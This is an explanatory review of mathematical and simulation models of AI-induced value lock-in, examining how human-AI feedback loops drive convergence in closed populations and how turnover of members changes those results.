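# Open and closed populations in models of AI-induced value lock-in

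## What is value lock-in, and when is a modelled population open or closed?

Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values or beliefs is dominant and persists, while the alternatives are marginal or gone. The term has entered debates about artificial intelligence because people and AI systems now learn from each other, and some researchers expect this to leave everyone with much the same views. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) define lock-in in nearly these words in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In their examples, a population may settle on a false belief, such as that the sun circles the earth, or, where a question has no true answer, on a harmful value, such as the acceptance of slavery.

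Both of those views were dominant for many generations before they lost their hold. A view can therefore stay dominant for longer than anyone lives without being permanent, so anyone who predicts lock-in has to say how long it would last and what could end it. Researchers study this with models, which are sets of rules for how each imaginary person picks up or changes a view. They solve the models on paper or run them step by step on a computer. Most of these models follow the same people throughout, but real populations constantly lose members and gain new ones, who start without the value and have to get it from somewhere.

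### What a model can mean by lock-in

In its simplest sense, value lock-in means that everyone in a population agrees. For example, if each of a hundred people holds either value A or value B, value A is locked in when all hundred hold it.

A modeller may also use "lock-in" to mean that the population's average has stopped changing. For example, sixty people might hold value A every year, even though five people switch from A to B each year and five others switch from B to A. This is a steady state, in which the overall statistics stay constant while individuals keep changing.

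Lock-in may instead mean an absorbing state, which a model cannot leave once it has entered it. *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (Jo, 2024) gives a clear example, using a simplified version of James March's 1991 simulation of how organisations learn. Once all the members hold the same wrong belief and the organisation's shared code of beliefs contains it too, the code has no member left to learn the right belief from, so nothing changes again.

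Agreement, a constant average and an absorbing (inescapable) state often occur together, but they do not have to. A hundred people who all hold A are not stuck there if one of them could still reconsider and choose B. Two camps that refuse to listen to each other can stay split sixty to forty forever, which is an absorbing state without agreement. The population in which five people switch each way every year has a constant average, but it is not locked in by the definition above, because B keeps its forty adherents. Full lock-in requires lasting agreement or near-agreement, and only its strictest version also requires an absorbing state.

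Even a single paper can use more than one of these senses. Qiu and colleagues' general definition allows alternatives to survive at the margins, while their formal one requires "irreversible" entrenchment. In their simulations and their analysis of real chatbot conversations, they instead measure the diversity of views, and they acknowledge that a loss of diversity is a weaker condition than complete lock-in. Falling diversity is a sign that people are becoming more alike, but it cannot show on its own that they will stay that way.

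### Closed and open populations

A modelled population is closed if it has the same members from start to finish. If the hundred people above are a closed population, every change in the count of As and Bs comes from somebody changing their mind.

If two of the hundred members die or move away each year and two newcomers replace them, the population is open, meaning that members leave and newcomers enter while the process runs. It still has a hundred members, so a population can be open without growing. The turnover rate, the share of the population replaced in one time step, is 2 per cent a year. If the two who leave are chosen at random, a member stays for fifty years on average, and about 36 of the original hundred remain after fifty years and 13 after a century. If the oldest always leave first, the last original member leaves after exactly fifty years.

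A turnover rate is hard to interpret without knowing how long a step is. In the model that Aoki, Lehmann and Feldman (2011) describe in *Rates of cultural change and patterns of cultural accumulation in stochastic models*, one newborn enters at each step and learns from somebody, and then one other member dies. With 25 people, the turnover rate is 4 per cent a step, and they count 25 steps as one generation.

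Turnover allows cohort replacement, a change in a population's average views that comes from older birth cohorts dying and younger ones entering. This cannot happen in a closed population. Suppose that sixty of the hundred hold A and that nobody ever changes their mind. Each year two old people who hold A die, and two newcomers who hold B take their places. After ten years only forty hold A. In a closed population, the same shift would require twenty people to change their minds. But if each newcomer had instead taken up the value of the person they replaced, the count would have stayed at sixty at the same turnover rate. Whether turnover changes the population's values therefore depends on where newcomers get theirs.

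### New people are not the same as new evidence

The word "open" has a second use that is easy to confuse with this one. Jo calls a system closed when nobody is replaced and the outside reality that people are trying to learn about stays fixed, and open if either condition fails. In turnover, a new person with a random belief replaces a member. In turbulence, a term Jo takes from March, the members stay but the reality changes, so a belief that was right may become wrong. Using one word for both is unhelpful when the question is about replacing people, because a model can have either without the other.

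A population can also receive fresh evidence about a world that never changes. In the mathematical model of Qiu and colleagues, a fixed set of members try to estimate a fixed number, and each takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement of it at every step. The population is closed in its membership but constantly receives evidence from outside. In the simplest model of Aoki and colleagues, by contrast, people come and go at every step, but the newborns only copy somebody and get no outside evidence about whether what they copy is any good.

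Newcomers sometimes bring new information, which makes the distinction between open and closed populations less clear in practice. In Jo's model, newcomers arrive with one of two beliefs picked at random, so about half are right by chance, and a recruit can restore the correct belief to an organisation that has lost it altogether. A newborn who only copies others cannot reintroduce a lost belief. Two models can therefore have the same turnover rate but differ in whether newcomers bring new information.

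It is less clear what counts as evidence for a value. A measurement can correct an estimate of a number, but no instrument measures whether loyalty matters more than honesty. Still, people learn facts that bear on their values and meet circumstances that make them reconsider. The nearest equivalent to a private measurement is independent exploration, which means acquiring a value or belief from one's own experience or reflection, without copying a person or an AI. Results about beliefs with a true answer apply to values only to the extent that independent exploration works like private measurement.

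### Where newcomers get their values

The standard terms for learning from others, as opposed to exploring independently, come from *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, a 1981 book by Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who borrowed methods from epidemiology. Transmission is vertical when a child learns from a parent, oblique when a child learns from another member of the parents' generation, and horizontal when people of the same generation learn from each other (Ram, Liberman and Feldman, 2019).

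Real generations overlap, which blurs the distinction between oblique and horizontal learning, according to *Model 6*, a chapter of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution. The distinction disappears in the model of Aoki and colleagues, where people of all ages live side by side. It is simpler to use "elder" for anyone already in the population from whom a newcomer may learn, whether a parent or not.

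The main route of transmission depends on the place and on the method of study. Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers*, reanalysed several sets of field data. Tsimane' adults in Bolivia recalled learning about half of their skills from their parents. When researchers observed Aka adolescents learning in the Central African Republic, parents accounted for 14 per cent of the learning and unrelated adults for 38 per cent. Much of this data concerns practical skills such as hunting, so the shares are a poor guide to how people acquire values.

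Values often spread through many-to-one transmission, in which a whole group presses the same lesson on an individual. Hewlett and colleagues describe hunter-gatherer camps in which everyone makes sounds of disgust when a child fails to share food. They distinguish this from conformist learning, in which the learner, rather than the group, chooses what to learn by adopting whatever is most common. They argue that both processes make the members of a group more alike and slow cultural change.

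One-to-many transmission runs the opposite way, from a single source to a large audience. Hewlett, De Silvestri and Guglielmino (2002), in *Semes and Genes in Africa*, name teachers, leaders, television and the Internet as such sources, and consider this route especially likely to produce rapid change. Calculations by Aoki and colleagues qualify this claim, showing fast spread for variants that the source itself holds. In one of their models, a population of 25 includes a teacher whom every newborn copies for as long as the teacher lives. A new variant of a custom that starts with the teacher has a 52 per cent chance of eventually spreading to everybody, which takes about 4 generations on average when it happens. If newborns copy people at random, the chance is 4 per cent and the spread takes about 24 generations.

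But a variant that starts with any of the other 24 people has only a 2 per cent chance of taking over. If all 25 are equally inventive and each comes up with one new variant per generation, the number expected to take over is 0.52 + 24 × 0.02 = 1 with a teacher, and 25 × 0.04 = 1 without. The teacher's position therefore affects whose innovations succeed, but not how fast the population changes over the long run. Change speeds up substantially only if teachers are much more inventive than other people. Aoki and colleagues warn that their assumptions are extreme and that the figures are suitable for comparing transmission routes, not for predicting real rates.

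### People and an AI learning from each other

People can now also learn culture from chatbots. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues use the title phrase for culture that machines mediate or generate. They sort the possible effects by three processes: variation (which ideas exist), transmission (how ideas pass on) and selection (which ideas people keep). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fall mainly under transmission. They learn from an enormous body of human writing, old and new. People then learn from them, which is social learning just as learning from a person is, so the models pass culture between individuals and between generations.

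In the older vocabulary, such an AI combines a many-to-one route with a one-to-many route. It draws on the writing and ratings of very many people, and very many people consult it. The teacher in Aoki's model has only the one-to-many route and holds one person's variant, whereas an AI holds some digest of everyone's. What newcomers hear depends greatly on how faithful that digest is and whether it favours the majority.

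Together, the two halves form a human-AI feedback loop, in which an AI learns from people, influences them, and then learns again from the people it has influenced. Developers train a model on what people have written and then adjust it to what people say they prefer. Some of its answers influence users, and their slightly changed writing and preferences go into the next version. Brinkmann and colleagues thought it inevitable that future systems would train on mixed human and machine content, and saw a risk to cultural diversity if a few models dominated. They also described the opposite danger, in which each person has an AI that echoes their own opinions and shared culture fragments. Their article presents a framework and conjectures they label tentative, and it does not establish which of these will happen. Population models in which everyone consults a single AI build in the first possibility.

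Machines can also add variety. Brinkmann and colleagues point to the game of Go, where the quality of professional play barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after the program AlphaGo beat a champion. Human players adopted some of the program's moves and then developed others that neither they nor the program had played before. But AlphaGo had learned partly by playing against itself, while the language models of the time learned mainly to reproduce human writing.

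In an open population, unlike in a closed one, the people who learn from the AI are no longer the same people who shaped it. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman expected a society to change less and vary less when grandparents and earlier generations influence it alongside parents, but they noted that those generations may not be alive to do so. An AI that keeps old writing in its training data removes that limit, because members who left the population long ago can still teach those who have just entered it. An AI that developers retrain mostly on recent writing would instead pick up whatever newcomers bring. Both are possible at any turnover rate, but a model with fixed membership can represent neither, so it cannot show what happens to a predicted lock-in when the people in the model are replaced.

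## Why does a closed population of people and one AI converge for good?

If the same people keep moving towards each other's views, they end up agreeing, with or without an AI. An AI affects which view they agree on. It can also stop later evidence from changing that view if people trust its answers enough and do not realise that those answers partly repeat what they already believed.

### Averaging among the same people

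Hendrickx and Martin (2017), in *Open Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse a simple version without an AI. Each of n people holds a number, such as a position from 0 to 1 on some moral question. At each step, two random people meet and both move to the midpoint of their numbers. For example, if one is at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, both move to 0.5.

One person moves up exactly as far as the other moves down, so the average of the whole population never changes. But the disagreement shrinks. Let V be the variance, which is the average squared distance from the population's mean. A meeting between people at x and y reduces the sum of squared distances by (x − y)²/2, so it reduces V by (x − y)²/2n. For two random people, (x − y)² is 2V on average, so the expected reduction is V/n. This leaves

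expected variance after a meeting = (1 − 1/n) × V.

In a population of 100, each meeting removes 1 per cent of the variance on average. About 37 per cent of the original variance remains after 100 meetings, and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. The variance may never reach zero, but no meeting can increase it, and people who already agree don't change their positions when they meet. The population approaches the average of its starting positions and stays there.

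The population converges for good only if its membership stays the same. A newcomer with a different view would bring back some of the disagreement that earlier meetings removed, and Hendrickx and Martin show that repeated replacements prevent full convergence. According to *Evolution of Descriptors in Open Multi-Agent Systems for Gossip Interactions and Beyond* (2020), the classical models in this field assume an unchanging membership, which allows researchers to derive results such as convergence.

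### Adding an AI to the average

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI to a related model. Each person starts with one inaccurate piece of private evidence about an unknown number and never receives any more. At every later step, a person's new belief is a weighted average of other people's beliefs and the AI's latest output. The AI's new output is a weighted average of its previous output and people's current beliefs.

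In a closed population, all the people and the AI provably converge on a single value under mild conditions. The main conditions are that influence can travel from anyone to anyone else through the network, that people keep giving some weight to each other, and that the AI keeps learning from them. The result does not cover a frozen AI, whose output never responds to people. If people kept giving weight to such an AI, they would all drift to its fixed value.

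The final value is a weighted average of everyone's initial beliefs, so the AI affects the outcome by changing how much each person's evidence counts. Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority group. If everyone's evidence counted equally, the majority would have 67 per cent of the influence on the outcome. But if people are ten times as likely to listen to any given member of their own group as to any given member of the other, the majority's share in the model is 78 per cent, even without an AI. With more extreme segregation, its share approaches 80 per cent.

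An AI that over-represents the majority (an amplifying AI) can make this worse. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in this example, if both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority supplies more than 80 per cent of the training weight, the final belief is further from the average of all the evidence than it would be without an AI.

If the AI retrains quickly, it keeps relearning beliefs it has just influenced, and almost no choice of training weights improves the outcome across a whole range of plausible networks and levels of reliance, though some choices do if it retrains slowly enough. Specialised AIs that each learn from the group with first-hand knowledge of one topic produce better outcomes than having no AI in all the cases considered. However, people converge in all these cases, so slower retraining or better training weights would improve the consensus without preserving any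 disagreement.

### When new evidence keeps arriving

In the averaging models, nobody learns anything new about the world after the start, so it is not surprising that a mistaken consensus survives. Qiu and colleagues' result in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* is more worrying because everyone in their model takes a new measurement at every step. A person who simply averaged their own measurements would get as close to the truth as they liked.

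Each person has a private belief, which is the average of their own measurements. The belief's precision, the reciprocal of its variance, represents how sure the person is entitled to be. Precision is proportional to the number of measurements, so someone with 100 measurements has 100 times the precision of someone with one.

Each person also has an aggregate belief, which combines their private evidence with what they hear from others. They weight each source by its precision after applying a discount for trust. For example, suppose a person's own measurements average 10, with a precision of 4, and the AI reports 16, with a precision of 20. If the person's trust in the AI is 0.1, they treat its precision as 2. Their new aggregate belief is (4 × 10 + 2 × 16)/6 = 12, with a precision of 6.

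Other members can see only a member's aggregate belief, not how much of it comes from fresh measurements. The trust matrix lists how much each member trusts every other member. An entry of 0 means ignoring someone, 1 means accepting their stated precision in full, and anything above 1 means treating them as more reliable than they claim.

Qiu and colleagues model a chatbot and its users as one AI connected to N − 1 people who do not talk to each other. The AI gives each person's belief a trust of λ₁, which represents how strongly it learns from people's preferences. Each person gives the AI's belief a trust of λ₂.

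Everyone mistakes the AI's answer for independent evidence. A person tells the AI what they believe, hears a summary that includes their own belief, and becomes more confident because the AI seems to agree. The AI then learns from this more confident person. Qiu and colleagues argue that developers make the reverse mistake when they train on users' preferences as if the AI had not influenced them.

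### The threshold for lock-in

Suppose that every person's precision rises by one unit. The AI adds up the reports of N − 1 people after multiplying each by a discount factor λ₁, so its precision rises by (N − 1)λ₁. When each person then consults the AI, they multiply this increase by a second discount factor, λ₂, and their precision rises by a further (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, even though no one has made a new measurement.

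If this factor is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last and the total stays limited. If it is above 1, each echo is stronger than the last and confidence grows without limit. The threshold is therefore

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1.

The general theorem uses the spectral radius of the trust matrix, the factor by which each step of repeated exchange multiplies confidence in the long run. For one AI and N − 1 people, the spectral radius is the square root of (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, because a round trip takes two steps and multiplies confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The square root is above 1 exactly when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is, so the threshold is the same.

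Consider a population of 101, made up of one AI and 100 people. If both trust values are 0.1, the factor is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. Small changes on either side lead to very different outcomes:

| Trust in each direction | Factor per round trip | One unit of confidence after 50 round trips | Aggregate belief in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.00003 units | Approaches the truth |
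| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1 unit | Approaches the truth |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | About 13,800 units | Stays away from the truth |

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the equations 15 times each for factors of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. At 0.9 the group's belief approached the truth. At 1.0 it still tended towards the truth, but the group was overconfident. At 1.1 every run converged on a false value.

Above the threshold, late evidence stops mattering because private evidence grows linearly while confidence from double counting grows exponentially. With both trust values at 0.11, a person's private precision after 100 steps is 100 times what it was after one step, but in the same 100 steps, or 50 round trips, the loop multiplies the earliest confidence by about 13,800.

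Older measurements have gone around the loop more times than newer ones, so they dominate the eventual belief. In this example, the equations give measurements from the first 10 steps about 61 per cent of the weight in that belief, and those from the first 50 steps about 99 per cent. A measurement at step 1,000 is as accurate as one at step 1, but it has almost no effect.

Below the threshold, early measurements have no such advantage. With both trust values at 0.09, a unit of confidence and its later echoes total about 5.3 units, whether the unit entered the loop early or late. People still count evidence more than once, but new measurements keep their influence and the belief keeps improving.

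Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, since in a group of 101 it is enough for both trust values to exceed 0.1. For a million users, the product of the two values would only have to exceed about one in a million. But this assumes that trust in each individual stays the same as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, suggesting that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends.

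If the AI treats the whole crowd as one source, as reliable as a single person, then λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the factor is λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to treat the AI's claims as more reliable than the AI reports them to be. Whether the condition is weak therefore depends on whether AI systems become more confident as more people agree with them, which the model does not establish.

### What the theorem proves

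The theorem as printed mistakenly uses the symbol for a person's private average, so it states that this average has zero probability of converging to the truth above the threshold. But a private average contains only the person's own measurements, so it converges to the truth no matter whom they trust. The proof in the appendix is instead about the error of the aggregate belief, for which the result makes sense.

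The proof also relies on approximations and overstates how quickly later measurements lose weight. But solving the equations directly supports its conclusion that, above the threshold, the aggregate belief never becomes exactly right, however much evidence people collect.

The belief the group settles on may still be close to the truth. With 100 people and both trust values at 0.11, the equations give a typical final error of only about 3 per cent of the typical error in a single measurement, because even the first few steps contain hundreds of independent measurements, whose errors largely cancel out. The loop would do more damage if the early evidence shared a flaw that only later evidence could correct. For example, before telescopes, people who looked at the sky were all likely to make the same mistake about whether the sun circles the earth.

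The size of an error means little for values that have no true answer. But if independent exploration works like measurement, early influences on these values still outweigh later ones when people mistake the AI's repetition of their own views for independent support.

The result also depends on a closed population, in which each member's private evidence only grows. Qiu and colleagues extend the theorem to cases where trust varies between people and changes slowly over time, but the members remain the same. The equations do not allow for newcomers, who would arrive with no measurements and no confidence built up from earlier rounds. The model also does not specify how long a step lasts, so it cannot show whether lock-in would happen within the members' lifetimes.

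Other forces could weaken the loop even in a closed population. Qiu and colleagues mention fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human data, and leave open how these would interact with the loop.

*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) presents a model of human cognition, data quality and AI capability with three possible outcomes: people and AI improve each other, reach a fragile balance, or decline together into a state with little diversity. In a simple simulation, greater reliance on AI can push the system into decline. The three outcomes suggest that a feedback loop does not have to end badly. However, the model reduces all of human cognition to one variable, so it has no individuals who could join or leave the population.

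### A simulation with language models

The mathematical model treats beliefs as numbers and the AI as a calculator. To study opinions expressed in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI language model, to simulate 100 people. The same language model played an authority whom the simulated people consulted. They believed the authority was an expert, but it got its views from them.

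The four topics came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The topics were whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the US Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was a disaster, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority formed a view from the group's opinions, and each simulated person then updated their own. Another language model scored every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with opposing statements at the two ends.

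On all four topics, the population lost most of its diversity and ended near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg topic, opinions started in two camps with an average near 0.5 and were tightly concentrated around 0.9 after 200 rounds. Qiu and colleagues report similar convergence across eight runs.

Averaging alone cannot explain this, because it would have left the population near 0.5. The language models must also have shifted the population's beliefs, perhaps by favouring popular opinions, as Qiu and colleagues suggest, or by leaning towards one side from the start. An earlier version of the simulation supports this. Its simulated people followed fixed mathematical rules, and only the authority was a language model. They began roughly undecided on whether Barack Obama was a good president and ended 89 per cent confident that he was.

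The instructions may also have pushed opinions towards the ends of the scale. Qiu and colleagues told the simulated people to take an "unambiguous stance" in fewer than ten words and not to call the issue complex. A score near the end of the scale also does not always mean a radical opinion. One end of the Ginsburg scale was the fairly mild statement that staying on was a personal choice and does not diminish her legacy.

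A design that Qiu and colleagues discarded shows how easily such choices can produce lock-in. In that version, simulated users added statements to a shared knowledge base that held only 100, so the lowest-ranked statements were dropped. In two of three runs, a single topic eventually filled the knowledge base. The topic was research integrity in one run and the thalamus, a part of the brain, in the other. When Qiu and colleagues removed the limit, the lock-in disappeared. They concluded that the limit was the main cause, reported this in their appendix, and built the simulation described above instead.

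Language models also may not change their minds as people do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK who read Reddit comments on three topics. The models changed their positions more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts, and chose neutral positions too often. When given people's real starting positions, five of the six models had no consistent bias in either direction, but none could produce realistic starting positions itself. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), the models' starting beliefs differed significantly from people's in 10 of 12 tests.

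Neither study tested the lock-in simulation, which avoids part of this problem by taking its starting opinions from real Reddit posts. But small, frequent changes of opinion could add up over 200 rounds in a way that real people's changes would not. The simulation shows that language models can converge through a shared authority, but it gave no one outside evidence after the start, so it does not test whether new evidence would break the consensus. Qiu and colleagues name this as a priority for future work.

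### Evidence from real chatbot users

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year on a site that gave access to ChatGPT's models. They used language models to extract about 5.4 million concepts, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and selected the 2.5 per cent most related to morality, politics or religion.

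Their main measure of diversity depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts lie in this tree. Conversations are diverse if most pairs share only a very large branch, and cover similar topics if most pairs share a small one. The measure does not record opinions, so two users who argue for opposite sides of the same issue can look alike.

Over time, value-related concepts became less diverse in conversations with GPT-4 but more diverse in those with GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues included concepts of all kinds, diversity fell for both models. They suggest that users may have moved some specialised tasks from one model to the other, but acknowledge that this would not explain the difference for values.

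They then tested whether new model versions made diversity fall faster, using a regression kink design, which compares the trend just before a date with the trend just after it. Most other influences on conversations change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch to a new version would suggest that the new version caused it. They had data for three switches, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5.

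On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches. The results for the GPT-4 switch and the first GPT-3.5 switch were robust on other measures. For the second GPT-3.5 switch, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant downward bend, and one pointed upwards. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence because something else could have changed around the same dates. They also say they do not know why the drops occurred.

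In a summary for general readers, Qiu and colleagues are less cautious and describe "noticeable and sustained drops" after new releases, without mentioning the mixed results. They also wrote in a workshop abstract that observations of diversity loss in ChatGPT usage data had prompted the study. If those observations came from WildChat, they used the same data to form the hypothesis and to test it, which makes the test less convincing.

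Another problem is that WildChat's users are an open population. Suppose half of a site's users ask about religion and half about politics. If those interested in religion leave, the pooled conversations become less diverse even though nobody has changed. New users with similar interests could have the same effect. Qiu and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that people who find the chatbot's answers unhelpful or repetitive may stop using it.

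Their partial answer is to compare users with themselves. They tested whether the conversations of each user in the most active 1 per cent became less diverse as more new versions came out, controlling for time, language, how much the person used the site and other factors. The regressions cover 181 to 272 users, depending on the measure.

All six estimates pointed towards less diversity, but only two were statistically significant. The main measure had a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. The six estimates also come from overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

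This comparison reduces the problem of people coming and going, but the most active users may differ from everyone else. It also measures whether each person becomes less diverse, while lock-in requires people to converge with each other. If one person increasingly talks about abortion and another about animal rights, each has become less diverse, but the two have not become more alike.

Randomised experiments could separate these possibilities. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies run them on their own chatbots, or that outside researchers use a browser extension that alters the chatbot's answers for only some users.

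## What changes when people leave and newcomers arrive?

Newcomers with their own views keep a population from ever agreeing completely, and they slowly pull its average view towards theirs. Newcomers who arrive without a view and get one from an AI disturb a consensus much less. Engineers and physicists worked out the first effect in models that contain people, devices or robots but no AI. The second effect appears when turnover is added to the lock-in model of Qiu and colleagues.

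### A population that never quite agrees

Hendrickx and Martin make their averaging model open by adding replacements. At each event, with probability p, a newcomer replaces a random person. Otherwise, two people meet and move to the midpoint of their numbers, as before. The newcomer's number comes from a fixed distribution with variance σ², regardless of the existing members' numbers.

The next newcomer will almost certainly differ from any consensus, so the population never settles on one. Instead, it approaches a steady state in which meetings remove disagreement as fast as newcomers add it.

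The size of the remaining disagreement follows from a simple balance if the population is large. A meeting reduces the variance V by V/n on average. A replacement removes one person's share of the variance, which is V/n, and adds a newcomer's share, which is about σ²/n. Gains and losses cancel when

(1 − p) × V/n = p × (σ² − V)/n,

which gives V = pσ². If 5 per cent of events are replacements, the variance among members settles at 5 per cent of the variance among newcomers.

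Hendrickx and Martin also derive the exact value for a population of any size:

expected variance = σ² × 2p(n − 1)/(p + 2n − 1).

If p is 1, nobody ever meets, and the members are n unrelated newcomers. As p approaches 0, the variance approaches 0, as it does in a closed population.

In the main example, n is 25, p is 0.05, and newcomers' numbers are spread evenly over a range of length 1, so σ² is 1/12. The formula gives a variance among members of about 0.0041, or 4.9 per cent of the newcomers' variance. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is about 0.064 among members and 0.289 among newcomers. Members therefore still disagree, but much less than newcomers do when they arrive. In a simulated run, the people who left tended to hold more moderate views than their replacements.

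The probability p is not the turnover rate. In this example, one event replaces 0.05 people out of 25 on average, so the turnover rate is 0.2 per cent per event. What determines the disagreement is how many meetings a person has before leaving. Here there are 19 meetings for every replacement, and a member takes part in about 38 meetings during an average stay. In a large population where people have m meetings each, the formula becomes approximately

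V = σ² × 2/(m + 2).

With 38 meetings the result is 5 per cent of σ², and with 1,000 it is 0.2 per cent. People have many thousands of conversations in a lifetime, so if each one moved both people to the midpoint, a society with normal human turnover would look almost unanimous. In the model, substantial disagreement can persist only if most conversations change people's values much less than that, or if people leave quickly.

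### Arrivals restore disagreement, departures do not

A replacement combines a departure with an arrival, and nearly all of its effect comes from the arrival. *Evolution of Descriptors in Open Multi-Agent Systems for Gossip Interactions and Beyond* treats the two separately. When a random member leaves a population of n, the expected variance falls by a fraction 1/(n − 1)², which is about 0.01 per cent for 100 members. Deaths do not make the survivors disagree, so if everyone already held the same value, the survivors would still hold it after any number of deaths.

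Hendrickx and Martin also consider a population that newcomers keep joining and nobody leaves. The variance again tends to pσ² if arrivals remain a constant share of events, which would happen if the number of arrivals grew in proportion to the population, as births do. If newcomers instead arrived at a constant rate while the population grew, more and more meetings would take place between arrivals, and the variance would tend to zero.

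Continuous arrival also leaves more disagreement than the same number of meetings would leave in a fixed group. With five meetings for each arrival in a large growing population, the variance settles at one sixth of σ², or about 17 per cent. If everyone had arrived before the same total number of meetings began, it would have fallen to about 0.7 per cent of σ². The difference arises because a growing population always includes recent arrivals who have had little time to move towards the others.

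These results are averages over many possible histories, so a single population may have more or less disagreement than the formula gives. They also assume that anyone can meet anyone. *Consensus on Open Multi-Agent Systems Over Graphs Sampled from Graphons* (2025) relaxes that assumption by placing members on random networks, and proves an upper limit on the expected disagreement in the long run. The limit applies to populations whose size varies between a minimum and a maximum, with a new network drawn whenever someone arrives or leaves.

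### Staying close instead of converging

If an open population cannot converge, a claim that it has "locked in" needs another standard. Franceschelli and Frasca (2019) propose one in *Stability of Open Multi-Agent Systems and Applications to Dynamic Consensus*. At each moment, there is a state where the population would come to rest if nobody else arrived or left. They ask whether a population that starts near this changing state will stay within some fixed distance of it, which they call the stability radius.

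Their condition treats each arrival or departure as a shove. Suppose that the population's size is constant and that, between shoves, each step multiplies its distance from the resting state by a factor γ below 1. If the shoves add at most S per step, the distance stays within

S/(1 − γ).

For example, if each step halves a population's distance from complete agreement, and arrivals and departures then add at most 0.1, a population that starts within 0.2 will stay within 0.2. The population can therefore remain close to agreement even though complete agreement never lasts.

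The guarantee holds only if something keeps pulling members back. Franceschelli and Frasca's example is a network of devices that each keep measuring a signal, such as planned power consumption, while averaging with their neighbours. Plain averaging has no such pull. One population that agrees on 0.2 and another that agrees on 0.8 would both stay there, so the distance between them would not shrink. In an open version of plain averaging, only the newcomers can move the consensus.

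Turnover also limits how well anybody can know what the population thinks. Monnoyer de Galland and Hendrickx (2020), in *Fundamental Performance Limitations for Average Consensus in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, consider members who try to estimate the average of the values that the current members brought with them. They prove that no method can eliminate the error, even if members have unlimited memory and pass on everything they know. The obstacle is that information about a person becomes useless when that person leaves. If people leave at random at a rate λ, the probability that someone has gone by the time a record of their value is s years old is

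1 − e^(−λs).

If 2 per cent of a population is replaced each year, 18 per cent of the original members will have left after ten years and half after about 35. If an AI had learned from the population's views 35 years ago, about half of those people would now be gone, and without newer data the AI would have no information about what their successors believe.

### The average moves to where newcomers are

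A population may be nearly unanimous about a value that is changing, so how far apart people are is only part of the question. Carletti, Fanelli and colleagues studied this in *Opinion Dynamics in an Open Community* (2007) by starting a simulated population in complete agreement, and gave a fuller account in *Birth and Death in a Continuous Opinion Dynamics Model. The consensus case* (2008).

In this model, 100 people hold opinions between 0 and 1, and each person has an affinity with every other. People mostly meet those who are close to them in opinion and affinity, with some randomness. When two people meet, they move to the midpoint of their opinions only if their affinity is high enough. Affinity rises between people whose opinions are close and falls between people whose opinions are far apart. After every T meetings, M random people leave, and M newcomers arrive with opinions drawn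 uniformly from 0 to 1.

If all 100 people start at 0.1 and nobody leaves, they stay at 0.1 forever, so in the closed version agreement is an absorbing state. With turnover, the population's average moves towards 0.5, the average opinion of newcomers. If meetings between replacements leave the average roughly unchanged, then after each replacement event

new average = (1 − M/N) × old average + (M/N) × newcomers' average.

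If M is 2 and N is 100, each event shrinks the remaining gap by 2 per cent, so half of the gap closes in about 34 events (0.98^34 ≈ 0.5). A population that starts at 0.1 would be near 0.3 by then and near 0.45 after 100 events. Carletti and colleagues found that this equation closely matched their simulations. If two people in a hundred were replaced each year, replacement alone would remove half of the old consensus in about 34 years.

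The population does not split apart while this happens. Each newcomer soon moves towards the majority, but the majority also moves slightly towards each newcomer. In Hendrickx and Martin's example with 25 people, it takes about 17 events (meetings or replacements) to halve any excess disagreement, but about 340 events, including about 17 replacements, to halve the distance between the population's average and the newcomers' average. The consensus would therefore look stable over a short period, even though it moves over several generations.

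Earlier members can still influence this average after they leave. If many meetings take place between replacements, a newcomer's value soon spreads evenly through the group of n members and makes up 1/n of the average. Each later replacement reduces that weight by a fraction 1/n, whether or not the newcomer is still there. In a population of 100, the weight falls from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent after 69 more replacements. Hendrickx and Martin note that the average therefore combines the values of present and past members, which makes it steadier than an average of the current members' original values.

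Carletti and colleagues also measured how widely opinions spread around the moving average. When turnover is low, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of people replaced per meeting, so four times as much turnover doubles the spread. When turnover is very high, opinions end up as scattered as those of the newcomers. The spread settled at the same level whether turnover began at once or after the population had already agreed, so an earlier consensus did not keep opinions closer together in the long run.

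Their results are less clear on how selective listening affects the spread. Carletti and colleagues write that the spread shrinks when people require more affinity before changing their minds. But their formula implies the opposite, because the spread grows with the time people take to reach agreement, and their fitted value for that time rises from 1,470 meetings with no affinity requirement to 8,030 with a strict one. The fit is good, but they treated this time as an adjustable parameter. When they measured it separately in a closed population, it roughly matched the fitted value in two of three cases.

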